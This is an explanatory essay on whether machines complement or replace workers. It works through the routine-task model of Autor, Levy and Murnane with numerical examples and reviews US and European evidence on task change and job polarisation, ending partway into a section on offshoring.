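# Do machines complement workers? The routine-task argument, Frey's account and the evidence up to generative AI

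## What does it mean for a machine to complement a worker?

Machines complement workers when cheaper or better machines raise the demand for human labour, and substitute for workers when they lower it. Labour economists have asked for decades which of these happens. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane put forward an influential answer, known as the routine-task argument. They argued that computers take over tasks that follow explicit rules and people move to tasks that do not, which gain in value because the routine part has become cheap. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford University, has revised that argument with several co-authors. The debate has reopened because generative AI (software that produces text, code and images on request) can perform many tasks that economists once thought safe from machines.

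### The terms

In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor (2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces output. A job is a bundle of tasks. An airline gate agent, for example, assigns seats, prints boarding passes and rebooks passengers who have missed a connection. Autor distinguishes tasks from skills, which are a worker's capabilities for performing tasks. Employers pay for skills only as workers apply them to tasks, so a skill can lose its market value even though the worker still has it.

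A machine is a substitute for some kind of labour if a fall in the machine's price makes employers want fewer hours of that labour at the going wage, and a complement if it makes them want more. Economists measure this with a cross-elasticity, the percentage change in the use of one input when the price of another rises by one percent. It is positive for gross substitutes and negative for gross complements (UC Davis, *4B. Cross-wage elasticity*), where "gross" means that the measure includes the effect of any change in how much the firm produces. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) give translation software that replaces an interpreter at a public event as an example of a substitute, and the equipment an anaesthetist needs to monitor a patient as an example of a complement. The same machine can complement some workers and substitute for others. According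 to Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *Profit Maximization*, universities came to employ more professors and fewer secretaries when professors began to do secretarial work on their own computers.

The elasticity of substitution measures how much producers switch between two inputs for a given change in their relative price. Autor's 2013 essay gives the example of the carmaker Nissan, which used robots heavily in Japan but sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level. Nissan could have used the same robots in either country.

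Steele and Cruz give the example of an office that uses 10 units of software and 10 analyst hours to produce 10 reports. An upgrade then doubles the software's efficiency. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, meaning that software and analyst depend on each other, output rises to about 13.3 reports. If it is 5, output rises to about 14.8. Output per analyst hour therefore grows more when software can more easily replace the analyst.

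Whether cheaper machines lead employers to want more labour depends on demand for the product as well as the elasticity of substitution, because cheaper production lowers prices and increases sales. In the textbook case of two inputs, constant returns to scale and competitive markets, the cross-elasticity of labour demand with respect to the machine's price is s(σ − e). Here s is the machine's share of costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and e is the elasticity of demand for the product, the percentage by which purchases rise when its price falls by one percent. Cheaper machines raise the demand for labour when e is larger than σ, because the extra sales then outweigh the shift towards machines in each unit produced.

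*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a one percent fall in the world price of AI in a Latin American economy, and the effect on workers depends on σ. If AI complements workers in the formal sector, formal employment and wages grow. If it substitutes for them, demand for formal labour weakens and informal work absorbs displaced workers. The simulation cannot show which assumption is true, since the modellers choose the value of σ before they run it.

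### Four levels

Whether computers complement gate agents also depends on whether we consider a single task, the whole job, the occupation or the labour market. A check-in kiosk replaces the agent in issuing boarding passes. Computers also help the agent rebook passengers quickly, and may well make the agent more productive across the whole job. How many agents airlines hire also depends on passenger numbers. If each agent can serve twice as many passengers but passenger numbers grow by only a tenth, the occupation shrinks. The agents who leave may then find better or worse work elsewhere, depending on the wider labour market.

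In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) states the optimistic case as a general rule about the tasks within a job: "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it." How far the rule holds depends on how closely those tasks depend on one another. For a whole occupation, his example is bank tellers. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to roughly 550,000 in 2010. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in the average branch fell by more than a third, but the machines also made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches grew by more than 40 percent.

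Autor himself warns against treating tellers as typical. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open the new branches, and tellers declined as a share of all US employment even while their number grew. Work can also pass from one occupation to another. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2016), there are fewer telephone operators than there used to be and more receptionists, so a study of operators alone would record only the loss.

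Some disputes in this field are partly about which workers are being considered. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, sort technologies into five kinds and call only one, the kind that creates new tasks, unambiguously good for workers. ITIF, a Washington think tank, objects in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) that much of the growth in productivity and living standards has come from other kinds of technology. ITIF considers workers across the whole economy, while Acemoglu and colleagues worry most about the people whose expertise a machine makes less valuable. They also grant that automation lowers prices and benefits others, so the two positions are closer than the tone of ITIF's reply suggests.

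The economist Joshua Gans raises an objection that is harder to answer in *WTF is pro-worker AI?*. Expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability to more people tends to lower the price of that capability. Mass schooling did this to reading and writing, yet few people would call schooling bad for workers. Gans also doubts that anyone can sort technologies into helpful and harmful ones before seeing their effects.

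### Three forces on the demand for labour

Economists usually add up these effects using terms from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs, output expands, and firms need more labour for the tasks that people still perform. The productivity effect can be small, because a machine that does a task only slightly more cheaply than a person fully displaces that person but barely lowers the product's price.

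The third force is the creation of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, point to the engineers, machinists and conductors who found work as railways replaced stagecoaches. A recent example is the data scientist, a job title that dates from 2008. Acemoglu and colleagues count 246,000 data scientists in the United States in 2024, with median earnings of $113,000. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour's share of national income falls, and real wages can fall too, even as total output rises.

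The third force has historically been large. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 330 US occupations and found that those whose share of new job titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start of a decade grew about 5 percent faster over that decade. They estimate that the extra growth of occupations with new titles accounts for about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. This is an association, and some of those occupations may have been growing for reasons that also produced the new titles.

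Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, estimated how wages and hours changed with automation and new tasks for 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by 8.2 percent. A 10 percent gain in new tasks went with an 8.5 percent higher relative wage and 26 percent more hours. Because the estimates compare groups with one another, they leave out any productivity effect that raised everyone's wages together.

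### A worked example: faster translation

Suppose that AI drafts translations and a person corrects them, which halves the time each text takes. James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) gives a formula for the hours of labour the industry needs, L = D(p)/A, where A is output per hour, p is the price and D(p) is the amount customers buy at that price. With competition, an unchanged hourly wage and no other costs, the price also halves. If the elasticity of demand is a constant e, customers then buy 2^e times as much. Since each text needs half the labour, total hours are multiplied by 2^e × 0.5.

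| Elasticity of demand (e) | Texts translated | Output per hour | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41 percent | doubles | down 29 percent |
| 1 | double | doubles | unchanged |
| 2 | quadruple | doubles | double |

The tool doubles each translator's productivity in every row of the table, but it cuts the occupation's hours by more than a quarter in the first row and doubles them in the last. So higher output per worker doesn't prove that a machine complements workers in the market. Acemoglu and colleagues make the more general point that a technology that augments workers in their existing tasks can lower their real wages, especially if demand for those tasks is inelastic. They advise against calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting".

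The break-even elasticity is 1 only because time and price fall in the same proportion. If the AI is costly, or if agencies keep part of the saving, the price might fall by only a quarter. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 2.4 to keep hours level.

The elasticity of demand also changes over time. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* recounts that the average adult in the early nineteenth century owned one set of clothing, so there was a large unmet demand for cheaper cloth. Bessen reports that output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over that century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew rapidly. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had plenty of clothes. US producers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes the fall partly to trade but mostly to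 technology that kept improving after demand had stopped responding to lower prices.

The early record for translators looks more like the first row of the table than the last. Comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) found in *Lost in translation* that translator employment declined where people took up Google Translate most, and that demand for foreign-language skills fell in other occupations as well. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* adds that translators' pay relative to the average worker's peaked at about the same time. But these figures do not measure e, because employment would fall if demand were inelastic and also if customers bypassed translators. Many users of Google Translate never hire a translator, whereas in the worked example a person still corrects every text.

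### What would count as evidence

If a machine complements a group of workers, employers want more of their labour than they would without the machine, and the effect should appear in employment, hours or wages. Where it appears depends on how easily other people can enter the occupation. Autor cites research finding that when US house prices rose, so many people became estate agents that agents' average earnings stayed flat. Flat wages with rising employment can therefore be a sign of complementarity.

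Rising employment with falling wages is more ambiguous. Steele and Cruz describe work by Autor and Neil Thompson on which tasks a machine removes from an occupation. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls; if it removes the inexpert tasks, fewer people qualify and pay rises. In either case, a count of jobs alone would mislead. Headcounts also miss changes in hours, because a freelance translator who gets half as many orders as before still counts as employed.

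AI may also change who gets the work. After adopting it, a firm may employ more people because it has hired experienced staff to check the software's output, but no longer hire the trainees who used to write the first drafts.

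## Why were computers expected to replace routine work and raise the value of the rest?

By the 1990s, economists knew that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. They called this pattern skill-biased technical change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that the phrase labels the correlation without explaining it. They wanted to know what computers do, and what people do with them, that makes educated workers more valuable to employers.

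An older account, dating to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen in 1974, described a race between education and technology. Its usual form implies that technology makes every group of workers better off, though some gain more than others. Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, points out that this prediction fits the American record badly. Between 1979 and 2017, the real weekly earnings of men with only a high-school diploma fell by 21 percent, while those of men with postgraduate degrees rose by 43 percent. A task-based theory can explain such losses more easily because it allows a machine to take work from one group while helping another.

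### What a programmed machine can do

Autor and colleagues treat work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and begin by asking which of these a computer could perform. Their earliest example of a computer is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. Modern computers are far faster, but like the loom, they carry out stored instructions that specify what to do in every contingency, and they work on symbols, such as holes in a card or binary numbers.

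A task is routine, in this sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, however interesting or hard people find it. Multiplying large numbers is routine, for example, though most people struggle to do it. Most adults can easily drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write down adequate rules for either, so Autor and colleagues classed both as non-routine. Whether a task is routine also depends on the setting. In his 2015 essay, Autor notes that robots install windscreens on car assembly lines, but replacing a broken one still takes a technician, who has to adapt to the particular car and damage.

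Many everyday tasks are hard to program because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." We can recognise a familiar face among a million others, but we usually cannot say how we do it. A child learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without studying the physics. Such tacit knowledge is of little use to a programmer, who must spell out every step and exception in advance.

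Autor (2014) named this limit Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. His examples include breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. The limit therefore makes some work hard to automate whether it needs little schooling or a great deal. Arithmetic and logic were easy to computerise because people invented them as formal systems with explicit rules, whereas sight, movement and common sense evolved, and engineers have to work out their rules from scratch.

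Autor and colleagues classify tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, and predict that the effect of computers varies across the four resulting categories.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace many workers. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers strongly complement workers. |
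| **Manual** | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

Machines had been taking over repetitive manual work since the Industrial Revolution. Computers continued that trend, but they could also take over routine cognitive work. Nineteenth-century technology had greatly increased the demand for clerks, because larger businesses had more information to process. Computers also created more information, but they could process it themselves. The falling cost of computing gave businesses a strong incentive to use them. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand.

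### Three postulates

Computers could replace bookkeepers without making managers more valuable. Autor and colleagues rely on three postulates to conclude that managers do become more valuable.

- **A1.** Computer capital replaces people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine tasks.
- **A2.** Routine and non-routine tasks are imperfect substitutes for each other.
- **A3.** More routine input raises the marginal productivity of non-routine work, which is the extra output from one more unit of it.

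Postulate A2 means that more of one kind of task cannot fully make up for less of the other. A firm cannot replace a manager by doing more calculations. But a computer can still take over part of a job. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, even though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

The paper illustrates A3 with two examples: legal research improves when a lawyer can search the literature comprehensively, and managers decide better with timely market information. Economists call two inputs q-complements when, as in these examples, more of one makes the other more productive.

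A1 is a claim about what machines can do, while A2 and A3 are claims about how tasks combine in production. A better machine could therefore make A1 false and leave the other two true.

### The model

Autor and colleagues put the postulates into one equation for the output of the economy:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

Q is output, which sells at a price of one. L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital, all measured in efficiency units (work done rather than hours spent). The exponent b (β in the original) lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. The remaining share, 1 − b, goes to routine input, whether people or machines supply it.

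L_R and C are added together, so computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks, with one unit of either doing the same work. Routine and non-routine tasks are multiplied together, so output is zero without non-routine labour, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one. Firms can buy as much computer capital as they like at a price of ρ per unit, and the model's other results follow from the fall in ρ as technology improves.

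A fall in the price of computer capital, ρ, lowers the routine wage first. A machine can supply a unit of routine work for ρ, so no firm will pay a person more than that. Once computers are in use, the routine wage w_R therefore equals ρ, and a one percent fall in ρ lowers the wage by one percent.

Firms respond by using more routine input for each unit of non-routine work. This ratio, θ, is (L_R + C)/L_N, and for small changes it rises by 1/b percent when ρ falls by one percent. By A3, the extra routine input makes non-routine work more productive, so the non-routine wage w_N goes up. In the equation, each wage equals the marginal product of that kind of work:

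w_R = (1 − b) × θ^(−b) and w_N = b × θ^(1−b)

Some routine workers can now earn more in non-routine work, so they switch. Routine labour shrinks even though firms want more routine input than before, so all of the increase has to come from machines.

### A numerical example

If b is 0.5, half of all income goes to non-routine work, and the wage formulas become w_R = 0.5/√θ and w_N = 0.5 × √θ. When the price of computer capital falls from 0.5 to 0.25, √θ has to be 2 for the routine wage to equal 0.25, which gives the second column of figures.

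| | Computer capital costs 0.5 | Computer capital costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine wage | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Routine input per unit of non-routine work | 1 | 4 |
| Non-routine wage | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-routine wage divided by routine wage | 1 | 4 |

Suppose 100 people can do only routine work and another 100 can do only non-routine work. Each supplies one unit of work, and firms at first use no computers. Output is then 100, and each group earns 50. When the price of computer capital halves, firms add 300 units of it and output doubles to 200. The computers cost 75, the routine workers earn 25 and the non-routine workers earn 100. Total pay has risen from 100 to 125, but the routine workers have lost half their income.

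In the full model, each worker has some ability at both kinds of task and chooses whichever pays more. For example, three workers might each be able to supply one unit of routine work or, respectively, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 units of non-routine work. At the old price, all three choose routine work and earn 0.5. After the price falls, routine work pays only 0.25. The first worker moves to non-routine work and earns 0.8. The second also moves but earns 0.4, which is less than before. The third stays in routine work and earns 0.25. So even in a model where anyone can change jobs instantly and at no cost, some of those who move into the more valuable work earn less than they did before the price fell.

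### What the model assumes and leaves out

Autor and colleagues treat computers and routine workers as perfect substitutes for simplicity. They note that their argument needs only assumption A1, that computers replace people more easily in routine work than in other work. If substitution were less than perfect, the routine wage would not have to follow the price of computers one for one.

Whether workers can move freely between jobs matters more for who gains. In practice, a bookkeeper may need years of training to become a manager, and may never get the chance. If workers could not move at all, cheaper computers would still make non-routine work more productive, as in the example with two groups of 100, but nobody could leave routine work to share in that gain.

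The unlimited supply of computer capital at a fixed price also favours workers. In the model, when more people move into non-routine work, the wage there doesn't fall, because firms buy more computers and keep θ at the same level. Owners of computers earn no more than ρ per unit, so the gains from cheaper machines go to labour as a whole. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Expertise* that, in general, workers ultimately receive all the benefits of automation if capital is in elastic supply. They fix the supply of capital in their own model so that wages do not rise automatically.

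Demand cannot run out either, because the economy in the main equation makes a single product and sells any amount of it at a price of one. Autor and colleagues also write a version with many industries, in which falling prices do matter, but they assume that demand for every product has an elasticity above one. Since the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task is still one, the formula s(σ − e) from the previous section implies that cheaper computers raise each industry's demand for non-routine labour at a given wage. The assumption about demand rules out the inelastic demand that cut the translators' hours in the earlier example.

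This version with many industries makes the theory testable. Suppose two industries both face a demand elasticity of 2, but routine input accounts for three quarters of costs in one and one quarter in the other. If the non-routine wage stays constant, a one percent fall in the price of computer capital raises the use of routine input by 1.75 percent in the routine-heavy industry and 1.25 percent in the other. Demand for non-routine labour rises by 0.75 and 0.25 percent, respectively. Industries that relied heavily on routine work before computers arrived should therefore have bought the most computer capital and changed their mix of tasks the most, and the authors found that pattern in US data.

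Autor and colleagues omit non-routine manual work from the equation because they expect computers neither to replace it nor to help it much. Cleaners and waiters use little information in their work, so cheaper information does little for them. Computers can still affect their pay indirectly. Autor argues that people spend more on such services as their incomes rise, which increases demand for the workers. But most adults can do these jobs with modest training, and Autor adds in his 2022 review that people who would otherwise have taken routine jobs tend to enter them, which holds wages down. The theory makes no firm prediction about the net effect on pay, so its claim that computers raise the value of the remaining work applies only to non-routine cognitive work.

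The list of tasks is also fixed, so technology can move a task from people to machines but cannot create a new one. Continued automation would then crowd people into a shrinking set of tasks. Autor calls the fixed list "a convenient fiction".

### The 2015 restatement

In 2015, Autor generalized the argument into the rule quoted earlier, that automation complements the tasks it cannot take over. He reasoned that most work needs several essential inputs, such as physical effort and judgement, or technical skill and creativity. Improving one doesn't remove the need for the others and usually makes them more valuable.

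His clearest illustration comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A product might take ten steps to make and be worthless if any step fails. If nine of the steps are each 90 percent reliable, all nine succeed only 39 percent of the time. A person who improves the tenth step from 90 to 99 percent reliability then adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a good product. If machines make the other nine steps 99 percent reliable, the same improvement adds 8.2 points.

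In his 2014 paper, Autor gives an example from construction. A worker with a shovel can do only limited good or harm in a day, while one operating a front-end loader can do far more of either, so judgement and control become more valuable as the machine gets more powerful. But a worker who can use a shovel and not an excavator will generally see wages fall.

Autor therefore attaches three conditions to the rule. Workers benefit if they can do the tasks that machines complement, if newcomers cannot easily enter those tasks, and if demand for the product grows enough as its price falls. The 2003 model largely assumes that these conditions hold. Its workers switch tasks freely, newcomers do not lower the non-routine wage, and demand is always elastic. Autor's restatement covers more kinds of work than the model's equation but supports a weaker conclusion, because the conditions have to be checked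 in each case.

In Autor's account, professionals met all three conditions. Computers made information cheaper for doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, demand for their services kept growing, and new entrants needed at least five to ten years of education. But computers also substituted for many of the medical secretaries, paralegals and research assistants who had previously supplied much of that information.

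### If machines enter non-routine work

In 2003, Autor and colleagues limited their claims to the computers of the time. They wrote that tasks demanding flexibility and creativity did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and that the need for explicit instructions limited what computers could do "at present". In a footnote, they mentioned neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns, as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

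By 2015, Autor saw two ways around Polanyi's paradox. One was to simplify the surroundings until a task became routine. In warehouses using the Kiva system, for example, robots carried whole shelves across a flat floor to a worker, who picked out the goods. The other was machine learning, in which a program infers the rules from examples. Any definition of a chair that lists its parts will exclude some chairs or include some tables, but a program trained on enough labelled pictures can learn to recognise one. Autor still found the results of machine learning "typically only so-so" and expected the obstacles to remain large.

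Seven years later, in his 2022 review, Autor took a different view. He divided the theory into the idea that work consists of tasks, which either people or machines can perform, and the claim that computers can perform only routine ones. He kept the first but wrote that AI "overturns" the second, because it can learn tacit rules that no programmer has written down. He expected machines to be able to do a growing set of expert tasks, just as they could already do routine ones.

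If a machine learns a task that used to belong to L_N, the task moves into the equation's bracket with C, where a person can earn no more than the price of the machine. In the numerical example, pay for a unit of that work drops from 1 to 0.25. People who do the remaining non-routine tasks may still gain, because A2 and A3 continue to hold for them. This is why Frey and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne redrew the boundary between the two kinds of labour in 2013.

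If machines could perform every non-routine task, the second term of the equation would become (L_N + M)^b, where M is the machine capital that does such work. The non-routine wage could then never exceed the price of M, even though the abundance of routine input would still make non-routine work more productive. At a price of 0.4 per unit, people would earn at most 0.4 for non-routine work, less than the 0.5 they earned before computers became cheaper.

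## What did data on job tasks show about computers?

In a 2003 paper, Autor and colleagues tested the routine-task argument by comparing US industries and occupations that adopted computers quickly with those that adopted them slowly, and examining how the tasks in each had changed since 1960. This comparison stood in for the ideal experiment they describe, which would need two identical economies, cut off from each other, with the price of computing falling in only one.

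### Turning occupations into task scores

A census records people's occupations but not what they do at work. The authors took that information from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the US Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help employment offices place job seekers. Government examiners visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics, such as training time and physical demands.

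The census uses only about 450 broader occupations. To connect the two systems, the authors took a 1971 survey in which experts had assigned a Dictionary occupation to each of 60,441 workers, and calculated average scores for every census occupation. They then attached these scores to workers aged 18 to 64 in data from 1960 to 1998, drawn from census samples and the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They used five of the 44 scores to represent the types of task in the theory.

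| Type of task | Dictionary score | Examples from the examiners' handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics required | Adding two-digit numbers (lowest level), analysing aerodynamic systems (highest) |
| Non-routine interactive | Direction, control and planning | Designing buildings, prosecuting a case in court |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | Operating a billing machine, measuring bottles |
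| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Packing eggs, attaching hands to watches |
| Non-routine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Driving a bus, pruning trees |

Some of these proxies are crude. The theory depends on whether a worker follows rules that a programmer could write down, but finger dexterity measures only whether the job needs nimble fingers, which surgeons also need. The mathematics score has a similar problem, because its middle levels include computing interest and discounts, the kind of calculation that computers took over.

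The scores also lack a natural unit, so a job that scores 4 does not necessarily require twice as much of what is being measured as a job that scores 2. The authors therefore converted the scores into ranks. They divided the 1960 workforce into 1,120 groups by industry, sex and education, ranked the groups on each score, and placed all later scores on the same scale, which runs from 0 to 100 in centiles of the 1960 distribution. The 1960 average is therefore 50. An average of 59 in a later year means that workers were then, on average, in jobs that would have ranked at about the 59th centile in 1960, not that they spent 9 percent more of their time on the task.

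### The shift after 1970

| Average centile | 1970 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 51.9 | 58.7 | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | 50.7 | 62.2 | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | 53.1 | 44.4 | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | 53.5 | 49.2 | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | 46.2 | 41.3 | −4.9 |

The first four rows moved as the theory predicted. Both kinds of routine work were still growing in the 1960s and began to decline at about the time businesses started investing heavily in computers. Non-routine manual work, about which the theory made no prediction, declined in every decade, and fastest in the 1960s.

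These figures use each occupation's 1977 score throughout, so they show only shifts in employment between occupations. Much of that shift was among women. Their average score for interactive tasks rose from 28 to 60 between 1970 and 1998, while men's rose only from 61 to 64. Women were entering managerial and professional jobs for many reasons, including more schooling and longer careers, and might have done so without computers. The national trend is therefore weak evidence of computers' effects, and the comparison between industries matters more.

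### Comparing 140 industries

The authors tested the model's prediction that routine-heavy industries would buy the most computers. They calculated the routine percentage of each industry's task input in 1960, then ranked 140 industries by the share of their workers who used a computer in 1997. Each extra percentage point of routine work in 1960 was associated with a rank 1.85 centiles higher in 1997, with a standard error of 0.48. Two industries 10 points apart in routine work would therefore be expected to differ by about 19 centiles in computer adoption, or roughly 13 percentage points in the share of workers using computers.

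The estimate is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But routine work in 1960 accounts for only a tenth of the variation in computer adoption across industries (the R-squared is 0.10).

The industries that computerised fastest also changed their tasks the most. The estimates for the 1990s imply that most of this change would not have happened without growth in computer use.

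| Task score within industries, 1990 to 1998 | Average change, per decade | Implied change with no growth in computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Non-routine interactive | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| Routine cognitive | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| Routine manual | −3.5 | +1.4 |

The figures in the right-hand column are less certain than they look. Computer use explains only 4 to 12 percent of the differences between industries in these regressions, and the implied changes have standard errors of about one centile.

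Industries that computerised quickly may already have been changing before computers arrived, so the authors repeated the comparison for the 1960s. They found no statistically significant relationship for any of the four scores, but the change after the 1960s is clearer for routine manual work than for analytic work. For routine manual work, the coefficient on computer use was +4 in the 1960s, −7 in the 1970s and −25 in the 1990s. For analytic work, it was already 7.5 in the 1960s, against 9.1 in the 1970s, and the difference is not statistically significant given standard errors of 4 to 5. Some of the apparent link between computers and analytic work may therefore be a trend that was under way before computers.

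The results also depend on the choice of scores. When the authors replaced each score with a combination of four related ones, most results kept their direction. But the link with routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s, and the link with interactive work was significant even in the 1960s, when it should have been absent. They concluded that a survey designed to measure tasks would provide a more complete test.

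They had more success ruling out other explanations. Once they accounted for computers, overall investment in machinery and buildings did little to explain the changes in tasks, and the results held when they controlled for each industry's imports and exports.

### Changes inside jobs

People can do different work under the same job title. In 1976, the Labor Department's careers handbook described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties, and mentioned typing, shorthand and callers. By 2000, it described many of them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

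To see whether this was typical, Autor and colleagues compared the examiners' scores for 470 occupations in the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary. In occupations where computer use grew most, routine cognitive work declined most and interactive work increased, though the first relationship was about three times as strong. The link with analytic work was weaker still, and routine manual work showed no relationship with computers. The examiners had rescored only some occupations, which accounted for 73 percent of employment and which they had picked partly because they expected changes.

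Tasks also shifted among people with the same level of education. Between 1980 and 1998, 92 percent of the decline in routine cognitive work that the authors attribute to computers occurred within education groups, as did 78 percent of the rise in interactive work. Firms that adopted computers were evidently doing more than replacing high-school graduates with college graduates. But only 24 percent of the rise in analytic work occurred within education groups, so most of it came from a more educated workforce.

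Between 1979 and 1999, surveys repeatedly asked West German employees which activities they performed at work, which gave researchers a kind of data that the Americans lacked. Alexandra Spitz-Oener used the answers to track tasks within occupations, without relying on examiners' ratings or on finger dexterity as a measure of routine work. She found that computers replaced repetitive manual and cognitive work and complemented analytical and interactive work. In her 2006 article, *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands*, she attributed about 36 percent of the recent rise in employees' education to changes in the content of occupations. Her results are some of the strongest support for the American findings because they come from a different country and a better measure of tasks.

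### The 60 percent estimate

The most quoted result of the 2003 paper is that its model can explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers. The authors first estimated how the proportion of college-educated workers in an industry or occupation varies with its task scores. They then used the task changes they attributed to computers to predict how much that proportion should have grown between 1980 and 1998, and got 3.7 percentage points per decade. Finally, they compared this with a standard estimate of the growth in demand, which economists infer from the numbers and wages of college-educated workers relative to everyone else. Demand grew by about 3.8 percent a year on that estimate, and the task changes account for 2.3 points of it, or 60 percent.

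The abstract gives the figure for 1970–1998, but the calculation covers only 1980–1998. For the full period, the authors could count only movement between occupations, which explains 20 to 25 percent.

The 60 percent estimate also relies on the task changes that Autor and colleagues' regressions predict from computer use. The changes they observed explain 1.5 of the 3.8 points, or about 40 percent, because the examiners' rescoring of occupations added nothing, on balance, to the demand for graduates. Their 2001 draft had put the share at 30 to 40 percent. They call the later calculation illustrative because it treats computers as the cause of task changes, when firms decide on both together. The task model seems to explain a substantial part of the rising demand for graduates, though perhaps less than half.

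### Polarisation

Clerks and machine operators do much of the routine work, and they tend to earn wages near the middle of the wage distribution. If computers replace them, middle-wage employment should shrink, and high- and low-wage jobs should make up a larger share of the total. Economists call this pattern job polarisation. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs together fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, according to figures by Autor that Job Market Monitor (2014) reprinted.

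David Autor and David Dorn linked the growth in low-paid jobs to routine work in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013). They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and measured how much routine work each had in 1980. Places with more routine work later adopted more computers, and their less-educated workers moved further into service jobs such as cleaning, catering and personal care. Nationally, service jobs' share of the hours worked by people without a college education rose by more than half between 1980 and 2005.

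Comparing places makes it harder to dismiss the link as a coincidence of national trends, but it does not show that computers complement cleaners. Either higher spending on services or an influx of former routine workers could produce the same growth, and data on places do not show what happened to individual workers.

Europe shows a similar pattern. In *Explaining Job Polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011) sorted occupations in 16 countries into low-, middle- and high-paid groups and measured hours worked from 1993 to 2006. Low-paid jobs gained relative to middle-paid jobs in every country, and high-paid jobs did so everywhere except Portugal. In the published version, which extends the data to 2010, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) report that the middle group's share fell by about 9 percentage points. BBVA OpenMind reports that even in Germany, with its strong manufacturing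 sector, production and craft jobs fell from almost 55 percent of employment in 1975 to between 35 and 40 percent in 2010.

An article on VoxEU disputes that Europe's job structure has polarised, arguing instead that it is upgrading, with growth at the top and decline at the bottom. Both sides agree that high-paid work has grown, so the dispute is mainly about low-paid work. That limits its relevance to the 2003 paper, which predicted that computers would have little effect on non-routine manual jobs in either direction.

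In *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?* (2014), Guy Michaels, Ashwini Natraj and John Van Reenen grouped workers by education instead of using task scores. Their data covered industries in the United States, Japan and nine European countries from 1980 to 2004. Industries whose investment in information and communication technology grew faster shifted their demand from middle-educated to highly educated workers. The technology accounted for up to a quarter of the growth in demand for the highly educated, a smaller share than the 2003 paper attributes to computers in the United States.

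### Computers or offshoring?

Firms can also send routine work abroad. Instructions precise enough for a computer are often precise enough for a supplier in another country, so a study that leaves out offshoring may attribute its effects to computers. Goos and colleagues report a correlation of 0.46 between how routine an occupation is and how easily firms could move it abroad, which is low enough for researchers to separate the two.

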